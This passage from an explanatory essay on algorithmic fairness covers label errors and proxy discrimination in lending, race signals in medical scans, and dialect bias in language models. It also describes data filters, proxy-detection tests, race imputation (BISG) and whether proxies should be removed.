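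Label errors can do harm even when proxies are weak. If the records show all 70 of group B's repayments as defaults, the data for the model without proxies contain 70 repayments among 200 people, or 35 per cent, and the lender refuses everyone. The gap between the groups is zero, but good borrowers in both groups are refused loans. Similarly, in Folktables, COMPAS and the German credit data, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate.

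Eight settings are too few to establish that proxy strength explains the pattern, since the datasets differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues therefore removed the most revealing columns from the Adult dataset one at a time. As the proxies got weaker, flipped labels had less effect on the gender gap. This is better evidence because the people and the original labels stayed the same.

### How realistic are flipped labels?

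The experiments treat the original labels as correct, but nobody knows whether they are. In COMPAS, the "true" outcomes are records of reoffending, which have the problems of arrest data. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding errors to a dataset, but not how much label bias it already had.

Real errors also follow patterns. Ceccon and colleagues flipped a set share of favourable labels across the whole disadvantaged group, but a lender's false defaults might all come from one branch with slow clerks. A model could learn those errors from the branch column even if the data contained only weak proxies for group membership. Weak proxies may therefore protect people less in practice than they did in the experiments. Few real datasets would have close to 100 per cent of one group's favourable labels wrong, so the results for 20 per cent are probably more relevant.

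Some of the results are also noisy. In the German credit data, the original gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten repetitions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. More surprisingly, when 20 per cent of labels were flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether gave a smaller gap in six of the eight settings, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, high-quality data about disadvantaged groups first to test models.

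Such data are valuable because a lender that trains and tests a model on the same kind of records can miss label bias entirely, since the test labels contain the same errors. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and compare them. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had laboratory results as well as bills. A second label that shares the first one's errors, such as reconviction alongside arrest, would help much less.

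## Do text and images also reveal protected attributes?

Text and images can also reveal protected attributes through redundant encoding, but they have no separate columns to check. A lender worried about its postcode column can test, replace or delete it. If the lender also asks applicants for a short letter explaining any missed payments, an applicant's name, choice of words, grammar and spelling may each hint at their background, and the lender can't remove every hint without losing the letter. Images are even harder to clean because a computer stores them as grids of pixels, and one pixel means almost nothing alone.

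### Race in medical scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. Radiologists have generally believed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. On the proxy-strength scale, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, and 0.81 on mammograms.

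Differences in build or illness between the racial groups explain little of the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, and recorded diseases scored no more than 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mostly show bone, hardly affected the predictions.

The researchers then degraded the images. Models usually predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They scored 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, and still beat chance when X-rays were reduced to four pixels by four. In another test, the team filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. The radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but the models still predicted race well.

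Gichoya and colleagues did not identify which features the models relied on. Some of the signal may come from how staff take the picture. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites research that found the angle of the X-ray to be a major contributor. Race is also easier to detect in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that, in heart ultrasound videos, models predicted race less accurately, did worse at other institutions, and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

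### Do diagnostic models use the signal?

A model trained to find pneumonia may not use information about race, even if an X-ray reveals it. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different races, but their experiments did not test whether they do.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of diagnostic models and measured how well each model's internal features predicted race, sex and age. Models that encoded these attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For models diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how strongly they encoded race and the gap between racial groups was 0.71. Encoding these attributes may contribute to the gaps, but something else about the models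 could have caused both.

A more direct test is to remove the signal and see what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with six general-purpose image models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. The models' features distinguished Black from white patients at 0.83 on average. But when the researchers removed the race signal and retrained the diagnostic step, its accuracy fell by only 0.0015 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Removing the signal for heart failure, which the features revealed less clearly, lowered accuracy by 0.018. The diagnoses therefore barely depended on the part of the race signal that was removed. The method removes only what a simple weighted sum can read, and a more flexible model could still predict race afterwards at 0.91.

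Even a large drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so deleting signs of age from an eye scan may also delete signs of disease. To distinguish these effects, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, paired each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. If the model had used age only because older people are ill more often, removing age should not reduce accuracy within these pairs. Across 12 combinations of model and disease, the loss of accuracy became too small to detect, which suggests the models had been using age and sex as shortcuts. The study did not test race.

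Unequal errors can also arise without a shortcut. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to using one decision threshold for everyone. If ill patients in one group tend to get lower scores than ill patients in another, a shared threshold will miss more ill patients in the first group, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group.

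### Does suppressing the signal help?

For race, recent results range from no effect to a possible improvement. In the table, a smaller gap is better.

| Study | Intervention | Gap between racial groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Remove race from the features | Diagnostic accuracy, best group minus worst | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP model | Remove age, sex and race | Ill patients called healthy, Black minus white | 0.095 | 0.044 |
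| Askari and Golnari, RAD-DINO model | Remove age, sex and race | Ill patients called healthy, Black minus white | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Sutariya and Petersen | Crop X-rays to the lungs | Average diagnostic accuracy, on outside data | 0.078 | 0.068 |

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports the largest improvement, but the improvement varied so much over three repetitions that it could be due to chance. The paper's result for age is firmer. With the BiomedCLIP model, the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054.

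Cropping is attractive because it is simple and reduces diagnostic accuracy only slightly. On outside data, Sutariya and Petersen found that it lowered the proxy strength for race from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them hid race better, at 0.566, but reduced diagnostic accuracy to 0.696. On data from the hospital that supplied the training images, neither method changed the race signal much.

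Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing every trace of group membership is the wrong goal. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have a disease. A model whose features look the same for both groups must flag the same share of each, so its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In one of their X-ray experiments, on fluid in the lungs, removing most of the signal of patients' sex halved the gap in error rates between the sexes from 0.10 to 0.05, but doubled the gap in how often a positive result was correct from 0.08 to 0.16.

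A hospital also can't assume that a model made fairer at another hospital will be as fair to its own patients. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of disease and protected attribute. In five of them, the models that were fairer on the original hospital's data tended to be less fair elsewhere.

### Dialect without any mention of race

In sociolinguistics, researchers play listeners recordings in different dialects and ask what the speakers are like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to language models. The researchers used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. A pair might be "he be working late" and "he usually works late". Without mentioning race, they asked the models to describe the writer, match the writer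 to a job, or decide a hypothetical criminal case.

The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When the text was the only evidence in a trial, they convicted 68.7 per cent of these writers, against 62.1 per cent of the others. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the writers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others. No court decides cases this way, but the comparison isolates the effect of dialect. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models' answers were much more favourable, so a company that tested only for open prejudice would have missed the problem.

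Those models are now old, but later studies still find dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate matched tweets separately and then together, and found more bias when the tweets were rated together. A lender whose software ranks letters against each other could therefore underestimate its bias by testing it on one letter at a time.

Dialect can also affect the labels in new datasets, since researchers increasingly use language models as labellers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models with questions about 35 matched pairs of texts, including whether a message was toxic or angry, and concluded that the models reproduced racial stereotypes. A researcher who trained a moderation system on such labels would pass the label bias on to it.

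Something similar can happen when companies train chatbots. They often use a reward model, which scores replies so that the chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally gave higher scores to replies in White Mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American Language. This could be reasonable if users want standard English, but companies should find out whether they do before training the chatbot to use it.

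Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race, because many Black Americans don't write this way and some other people do. The test material may also be artificial. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extended the method to Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, but a language model wrote those versions, so they partly reflect how the model imitates Nigerian writing. Two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

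Some text carries little racial information that matters to the task. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that uses pathology reports to identify where a cancer is. Few of the model's features also helped to predict race, and removing them changed accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points. Pathologists describe tissue in technical language, which probably reveals less about the patient's background than a letter in the patient's own words would.

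### Names on CVs

Economists have long tested employers by sending out CVs that are identical except for the name. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same test on language models, with less consistent results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of these audits:

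- Across 42 templates for asking for advice, models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for Black women.
- In hiring emails, models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on the wording of the request.
- In 750,000 requests about hiring and pay, models favoured names that sounded white and female, which reverses the usual expectation about sex.
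- Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring, lending and medical triage, having registered their plan in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that asking a model to rate applicants instead of ranking them could matter about as much as the applicants' demographics. This may explain part of the disagreement between audits. A lender should therefore test its software with the same instructions it uses for real applicants, since a reassuring result from another set-up may not apply.

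A name audit that finds no bias shows only that changing the name made no detectable difference. It doesn't test the effect of dialect, university or membership of a Black students' society. Deleting names also leaves these other signals in place, and nine models with publicly available weights could still infer demographic identity from CVs with the identifying details removed.

### How a "quality" filter chooses whose writing to keep

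Companies build language models from billions of web pages, far more than people could read, so they use automatic filters to decide which pages to keep. The filter for GPT-3, the OpenAI model released in 2020, worked roughly as follows:

1. The developers collected texts they considered good, including Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended.
2. They collected ordinary web pages for contrast.
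3. They trained a simple model to tell the two collections apart from the words in them.
4. The model scored every other page by how closely it resembled the good collection.
5. The developers kept mostly high-scoring pages, along with a few low-scoring ones for variety.

"Quality" here is a construct, and resemblance to the chosen texts is its target proxy. The filter isn't given any information about who wrote a page, but if some groups wrote fewer of the chosen texts and write differently, their pages will get lower scores.

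*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) tested a copy of this filter on articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy. An accurate report by a student at a small rural school could score lower than a less accurate one that sounded more like the reference texts.

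Simpler filters can do more damage. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of English web text, deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recovered the deleted pages and used a model to estimate the dialect of each. The filter had removed 42 per cent of the text in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in white-aligned English. The exact figures are uncertain because the model can misjudge dialect, but such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. The filter also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, because it took no account of how a page used a word.

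Developers filter collections of captioned images differently. They use a model called CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image, then discard low-scoring pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) audited this step on a large public collection and found that it was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions. Some of these groups were already rare in the collection. If 2 per cent of captions come from one region, and the filter keeps 20 per cent of those but 40 per cent of the rest, the region's share falls to about 1 per cent.

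### What would a fairer filter cost?

Much of the web is spam, duplicated advertising, abuse or garbled machine translation, and training on it wastes money and can make a model worse, so there are good reasons to filter it. Hong and colleagues note that the designers of image filters supported their choices with test results, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Those results are evidence that filtering works, but only for what the tests measure, and ImageNet has its own problems with categories. Gururangan and colleagues also cite research in which aggressive use of the GPT-3 filter made models perform worse.

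Developers can't realistically read every page by hand. C4 contains about 365 million pages after filtering, which would take one person roughly 3,000 years of full-time work to read at one page a minute. Removing the word list would be easy but would let in more pornography and abuse, which the developers would have to deal with later. They could replace the list with a model that considers context, but running one over the whole web takes more computation than matching words, and the model could have its own dialect bias. To set a minimum share for each dialect, they would have to estimate the dialect of every page, with all the errors of an imputed attribute.

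Broadening the collection of good texts and then checking what the filter rejects would take much less work. At the same reading speed, one person could read 2,000 rejected pages in under a week. That is too few to find every problem, but a gap as large as 42 versus 6 per cent would be hard to miss if the sample included enough writing from each group.

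## How can proxies be detected?

Researchers have several ways to look for proxies. They answer different questions, so a column can pass one test and fail another.

| Question | Kind of test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the columns contain information about the group? | Association | The data |
| Does the model use that information? | Proxy use | The data and the model's code |
| How does group membership reach the decision? | Causal | A diagram of what causes what |
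| Do the reasons for a decision fit only one group? | Formal explanation | The model and known facts about the applicants |

None of these tests can show what a lender intended, although some definitions of proxy discrimination that Tschantz surveys depend on intention. The tests also usually require data on group membership, which lenders often lack.

### Is the information there?

In the lending example, 80 per cent of group B but only 10 per cent of group A live in district N. The correlation between district and group is 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing an applicant's district removes about 40 per cent of the uncertainty about their group. District has a proxy strength of 0.85, on the measure Ceccon and colleagues use.

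These measures average over everyone, so they can miss a value that reveals a lot about a few people. Suppose ten of the lender's 1,000 applicants work at a certain community centre, and nine of them belong to group B. A yes-or-no column for working there has a proxy strength of only 0.51, because it gives almost no information about the other 990 applicants. But a model could still learn to treat those ten differently.

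US lenders have looked for proxies for decades, mostly without an agreed measure. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 interviews to study how financial institutions do this. Many institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and one interviewee complained that regulators had given no "concrete, crispy, guidance".

### Sharma's test, step by step

Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of a column. It works as follows:

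1. Choose a group and find its share of all applicants, π. For group B, π is 30 per cent.
2. Divide the column's values into regions. Each district can be a region, while a numerical column such as income needs cutting into bands.
3. Find the region where the group's share is highest. In district N, group B's share is 77.4 per cent.
4. Choose *B*, the strength of evidence that makes a column count as a proxy.
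5. Calculate the threshold *T* = *B*π/(1 − π + *B*π).
6. Flag the column if the highest share is at least *T*.

*B* is a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more common a region is among members of the group than among everyone else. Since 80 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A live in district N, the district's Bayes factor is 8. At *B* = 5, the threshold is 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent, and the test flags the district column. At *B* = 10, the threshold is 3/3.7, or 81 per cent, and the column passes.

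Proxies for small groups would be very hard to find under a simpler rule that flagged any column with a region where the group's share reaches, say, 95 per cent. To reach that share, a region would need a Bayes factor of 19 if the group makes up half of all applicants, but about 614 if it makes up 3 per cent.

Sharma compared the test with older measures on simulated data in which 20 per cent of people belonged to the group. The table shows the results for the strongest links. The ranking score is on the same scale as proxy strength.

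| Simulated column | Correlation | Ranking score | Highest group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share rises steadily | 0.65 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Group concentrated in one range of values | 0.02 | 0.52 | 91% |
| Rare value, held mostly by the group | 0.19 | 0.51 | 92% |

A more flexible model would probably have had a higher ranking score on the second column, but no model could score well on the third, because only 1 per cent of people have the rare value.

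The test also gave more specific answers on the Adult census data, identifying "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. By mutual information, being from the United States was more informative about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander than being from China, India or Vietnam. That is correct on average because so many people in the data are from the United States, but it doesn't help much in finding proxies.

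The size of the regions affects the result. A region containing everyone only gives the group's overall share, while a region containing one person gives 100 per cent if that person belongs to the group. Sharma therefore recommends comparing *T* with a cautious lower estimate of the share. For the community centre, the observed share is 90 per cent and the Bayes factor is 21. With only ten people, however, the lower estimate is about 67 per cent, so the column would narrowly pass at *B* = 5.

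The test also examines one column at a time, so it would miss the earlier example in which neither renting nor living north of the river revealed anyone's group, but the two together revealed everyone's. Calculating proxy strength for all the columns together would catch it, which gives a lender good reason to use both methods.

### Who chooses *B*?

The formula doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. A low *B* flags more harmless columns, and the lender may lose useful information by removing them. A high *B* lets more proxies through, which mostly harms applicants. Choosing between these risks is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described.

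Sharma says that *B* should reflect the organisation's position and expertise, and suggests choosing it by reference to the Bayes factors of columns that people already accept, such as credit scores. This keeps the lender's decisions consistent, but it assumes that those columns should have been accepted. If credit scores reveal a great deal about race, using them as the standard would allow other columns to reveal as much.

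A low *B* can also produce odd results. Sharma set *B* at 3 and tested education as a proxy for the category "some other race" in Californian census data. The group made up 11.7 per cent of the data and, by the cautious estimate, 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma. This was above the threshold of 28 per cent, so the test flagged education, although most people without a diploma belonged to other groups.

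Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. This doesn't make the formula wrong, and anyone can check it with a calculator. But the lender chooses both *B* and the regions, so an outsider should ask for each column's Bayes factor as well as its pass or fail result.

### Does the model use it?

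A lender could keep a revealing column in its files without the model ever using it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore look inside the model. They divide it into components, such as the individual questions in a decision tree, which is a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. They then measure two things:

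- **Association:** how well the component's result predicts the group, and how well the group predicts the result.
- **Influence:** how often the decision would change if the component's result were replaced with that of another, randomly chosen person.

They treat a component as a proxy in use only if both numbers exceed chosen thresholds.

Suppose the lender's model uses only district, with a cut-off of 15 per cent risk. If we replaced each applicant's district with that of another applicant chosen at random, the decision would change about 43 per cent of the time, so the influence of district is high. With a cut-off of 25 per cent, the lender approves everyone and the influence is zero, although district still predicts group equally well.

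Looking inside the model also helps distinguish cases that look the same from outside. A bank might lend in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode and refuse applicants from two others, with the choice of postcodes unrelated to race. Another bank might favour white postcodes and hide this by also making offers to Black applicants who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Both banks could make offers to Black and white applicants at equal rates, but only the second uses a model component that separates the races.

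Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data without the gender column. The tree first split the data by the "relationship" column, which was both influential and strongly associated with gender, since two of its values are "husband" and "wife". The researchers also examined a promotion rule from a US Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. On their association scale from 0 to 1, the whole rule scored 0.044 for race, but the parts for lieutenants and captains scored 0.051 and 0.060. The differences are small, but they show that a whole decision can look less connected to race than its parts.

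Scores on this scale aren't comparable with scores for proxy strength. District N scores 0.24 on this scale and 0.85 for proxy strength, so a lender can't use the same threshold for both.

Finding that a model uses a proxy doesn't show that the use is unjustified. In a model trained on Japanese credit records, an applicant's joblessness was more closely associated with gender than the final decision was, but a lender could reasonably argue that it needs to know whether borrowers have a job. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a proxy's use is justified, and call them a "normative judgment oracle".

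The method has two main weaknesses. It can miss many small components that each have little influence but together have a lot, which is probably how proxies often work in large models. Its verdict also depends on how the model's code is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four seemingly reasonable properties, because a proxy's effects can cancel out. Their own definition therefore uses the code, so two models that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. A dishonest lender could exploit this by rewriting its model. Datta and colleagues' software handled decision trees and other fairly simple models, but not deep learning.

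### By which path?

Causal methods examine how group membership affects a decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The tester labels some variables as proxies, then imagines setting a proxy to one value and then another, regardless of what would normally determine it. If the model's predictions have the same distribution either way, the model does not discriminate by proxy on that variable.

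Suppose high insurance premiums in district N leave its residents with £2,000 less in savings, and the lender's model adds one percentage point of risk for every £1,000 less that an applicant has saved. The effect of moving someone into the district is

direct weight on district + (effect of district on savings × weight on savings)

If the lender deletes the district column, the direct weight is zero, but the effect is still 0 + (−2 × −1) = 2 points. Deleting a proxy is certain to remove its influence only if the proxy doesn't affect any of the remaining columns.

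Kilbertus and colleagues work with proxies partly because it is hard to say what it would mean to change someone's race while keeping everything else the same. Changing a name or an address is easier to imagine, and sometimes possible in an experiment.

Some paths may be acceptable. At the University of California, Berkeley, women once had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. People who consider the choice of department a fair reason for the difference will find no discrimination in these figures, but those who think schools steered girls away from certain subjects may disagree.

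Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to judge the paths by which a protected attribute can influence a decision. The sceptical approach treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a variable that people have accepted as a fair reason for the decision. The more lenient approach allows every path unless it passes through a proxy. It is easier to apply, but it will miss any proxy that nobody thought to label.

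*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes Prince and Schwarcz's narrower view, in which a practice is proxy discrimination only if the proxy predicts the outcome because of the protected trait. If an insurer predicts future health from membership of a Huntington's disease support group, the prediction works because of the inherited mutation that causes the disease, so this is proxy discrimination. Suppose instead that education affects both people's vocabulary and whether they are religious. A hiring system that uses vocabulary to judge qualifications might disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would treat this as another kind of indirect discrimination.

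The main difficulty is knowing which diagram is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone can't settle this in general, since different causes can produce identical data. Such a match requires unusual coincidences, but they argue that these can easily arise when people design predictive models. As the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out, the conclusions are valid only if the diagram is. A lender that draws its own diagram could leave out an inconvenient arrow, though its critics would then have a specific diagram to dispute.

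### Do the reasons fit only one group?

The tests described so far examine a column or a whole model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) instead examines a single decision, looking for a minimal set of facts about the applicant that guarantees it. A computer can find such a set by removing the facts one at a time and restoring any whose removal could change the decision.

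In Sonna and Grastien's example, based on the German credit data, a model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation involves his age, savings and marital status, the length of his last loan, and the purpose of the new one, but not his gender. However, Yahya is single and wants a car, and the data contain no single women who applied for a car loan, so the explanation fits only men. A decision can have several minimal explanations, and they call a decision process biased if, for at least one person, every explanation either uses the protected attribute or fits only one group.

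An applicant could understand this kind of result more easily than a correlation, but the test is very strict. "Lives in district N" would pass, because it fits 70 members of group A as well as 240 of group B. The rule about car loans is also fragile, because one single woman with a car loan would break it, and it may reflect who happened to apply or how clerks recorded them.

### Guessing the missing attribute

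Most of these tests need a column for the protected attribute. US lenders other than mortgage lenders usually have no data on race, so they and their regulators often impute it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes its use in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics objected that guesses about race were too unreliable for cases with such large consequences. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered similar methods.

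BISG combines two facts from the census. One is the racial make-up of people with a given surname. The other is the proportion of each racial group's total population that lives in a given area. Suppose 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02 per cent of all members of group B and 0.01 per cent of all members of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

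(0.6 × 0.02)/(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 75 per cent

A newer version also uses first names. Both versions assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This isn't quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near one another.

### How wrong are the guesses?

Some states record voters' self-reported race, so researchers can check the guesses against it. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) checked them for more than 38 million registered voters in six southern states, using the version of the method that includes first names. The table shows how often the race rated most likely matched the one the voter reported.

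| Self-reported race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Marriage explains part of the gap between women and men. The method will often classify a Hispanic woman as white if she takes a white husband's surname. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race with the same surname. The method correctly classified only 10.9 per cent of the Hispanic women, but 50.6 per cent when it used their earlier surnames.

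Auditors can avoid some errors by keeping the probabilities for each race instead of assigning each person to the most likely one. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that assigning every Florida voter to one race overestimated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities underestimated those shares by only 1.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

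Assigning each person to one race can also hide discrimination. Suppose the lender refuses 30 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A. If 10 per cent of the people it classes as group B really belong to group A, and 20 per cent of those it classes as group A belong to group B, it will measure refusal rates of 28 per cent for group B and 14 per cent for group A, a gap of 14 points instead of the true 20. Chasalow and colleagues show that the measured gap always shrinks in this way if people of the same race in the same area get the same results whatever their surname.

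That condition often fails. If misclassified people differ from others of their race in income or neighbourhood, the measured gap can be too large. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps and others in which it understated them. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43 per cent. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that health estimates based on imputed race were often too high for minority groups. Because the size and direction of the error vary, a lender can't simply add a fixed correction.

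A model that treats the guessed groups equally is not necessarily fair. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that predictions can be unrelated to people's most likely group but still related to their real one.

Sharma's test can also miss a proxy when people's group membership is guessed. Suppose an imputation method gives every member of a group a 90 per cent chance of belonging and everyone else a 10 per cent chance. A region where the group's true share is 95 per cent will then appear to have a share of 86 per cent, which may fall below the test's threshold. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to allow for this, using a sample of people whose group is known. But this correction fails for postcodes, because BISG already uses the address to guess race, so its errors depend on the column being tested. The lender therefore can't reliably use BISG to test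 its district column.

### Why not just ask?

The obvious way to detect a proxy is to collect data on the attribute it may stand in for. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares three ways of doing so. Asking people is usually the most accurate, but many won't answer. Paying others to label people from photographs or text gives more complete data but more errors, and some attributes, such as sexuality, aren't visible in a photograph. Statistical guessing is cheap and works for large datasets, but it is the least accurate when used alone.

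Privacy is the most common objection. Records that help an auditor find discrimination can also help someone discriminate, and governments may demand them. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of US immigration enforcement, where data on birthplace or language could help officials work out who lacks legal status. Even removing names may not protect people, because others can sometimes re-identify them.

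Data that people agree to share for one purpose may also be used for another. US prisons introduced a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to assess the risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics companies, far fewer of them disclosed it. A lender that loses applicants' trust may likewise end up with worse data.

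The categories can cause harm too. A form with two genders misdescribes non-binary people, and a single Asian and Pacific Islander category can hide a disadvantaged group inside a larger one. The right category depends on how the discrimination works. If a loan officer reacts to an applicant's surname or accent, the relevant category is the race the officer perceives, which may differ from the one the applicant would report.

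Most of these objections also apply to guessing, and the objection about consent applies more strongly, because an applicant can leave a question about race blank but may never learn that a lender has guessed the answer. Guessing is spreading to more sensitive attributes. Chasalow and colleagues' method needs only lists of typical names, which a language model can write, and they tested it by inferring the religious sects of Lebanese voters. Researchers could use it to find previously unmeasurable discrimination, but it could also help a government identify members of a sect.

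Andrus and Villeneuve don't oppose all data collection, but they want organisations to state specific, limited uses, tell people later how they used the data, and start from the needs of the communities concerned. They also note that small samples and interviews can reveal unequal treatment. A lender might ask a few thousand volunteers and keep their answers away from anyone who makes loan decisions, although volunteers may not be typical of its applicants. The Dutch student-finance audit used group figures from Statistics Netherlands instead of asking people or guessing.

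## Should proxies be removed, altered or kept?

Deciding whether to remove, alter or keep a proxy is easy if it predicts the outcome only because it reveals a person's group. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of native language, which in some countries closely follows race but has little direct effect on insurance claims. Diabetes is a harder case. It raises medical costs for anyone who has it, so a health insurer has a good reason to ask about it, but it may also be more common in some ethnic groups and so carry information about ethnicity.

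Some people would remove a proxy variable, and others would keep it if the task justifies it. A compromise is to keep only the part of its predictive power that doesn't depend on group membership.

### The dispute over legitimate predictors

The case for removing a proxy is mostly practical. Applicants can understand removal, auditors can check it, and the lender needs no further data on race once it knows which column to delete. Removal also stops lenders from defending a proxy by saying that it predicts well, which they could say of almost any proxy.

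Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for keeping justified predictors. Nearly every commonly used variable correlates at least slightly with a protected attribute, so a strict rule against proxies would leave few predictors. Even a strong correlation may be acceptable, as with education in hiring. They usually favor estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cut-off to everyone.

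They also argue that leaving information out can harm the people the omission was meant to protect. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 per cent of the time. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. A judge who ignored sex would therefore detain some women who were less risky than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

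A bank can even discriminate deliberately by leaving out relevant information. Suppose it judges risk by neighbourhood alone. Its predictions may be right on average for both groups in every neighbourhood, yet it will refuse creditworthy people who live in risky ones. This bank needs to add variables such as income and credit history rather than remove any.

The argument is harder to accept when better columns don't exist. In the earlier lending example, only group predicts default, so the most accurate model would use group. At a cut-off of 15 per cent, it would refuse all 300 members of group B, although 240 of them would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel could reply that the lender should look for better data. They also accept that a wider aim, such as improving the distribution of wealth, might justify different standards for different groups. Their approach relies on accurate outcome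 data, and they admit that there is no easy solution when the only available records, such as arrests, reflect different treatment of groups.

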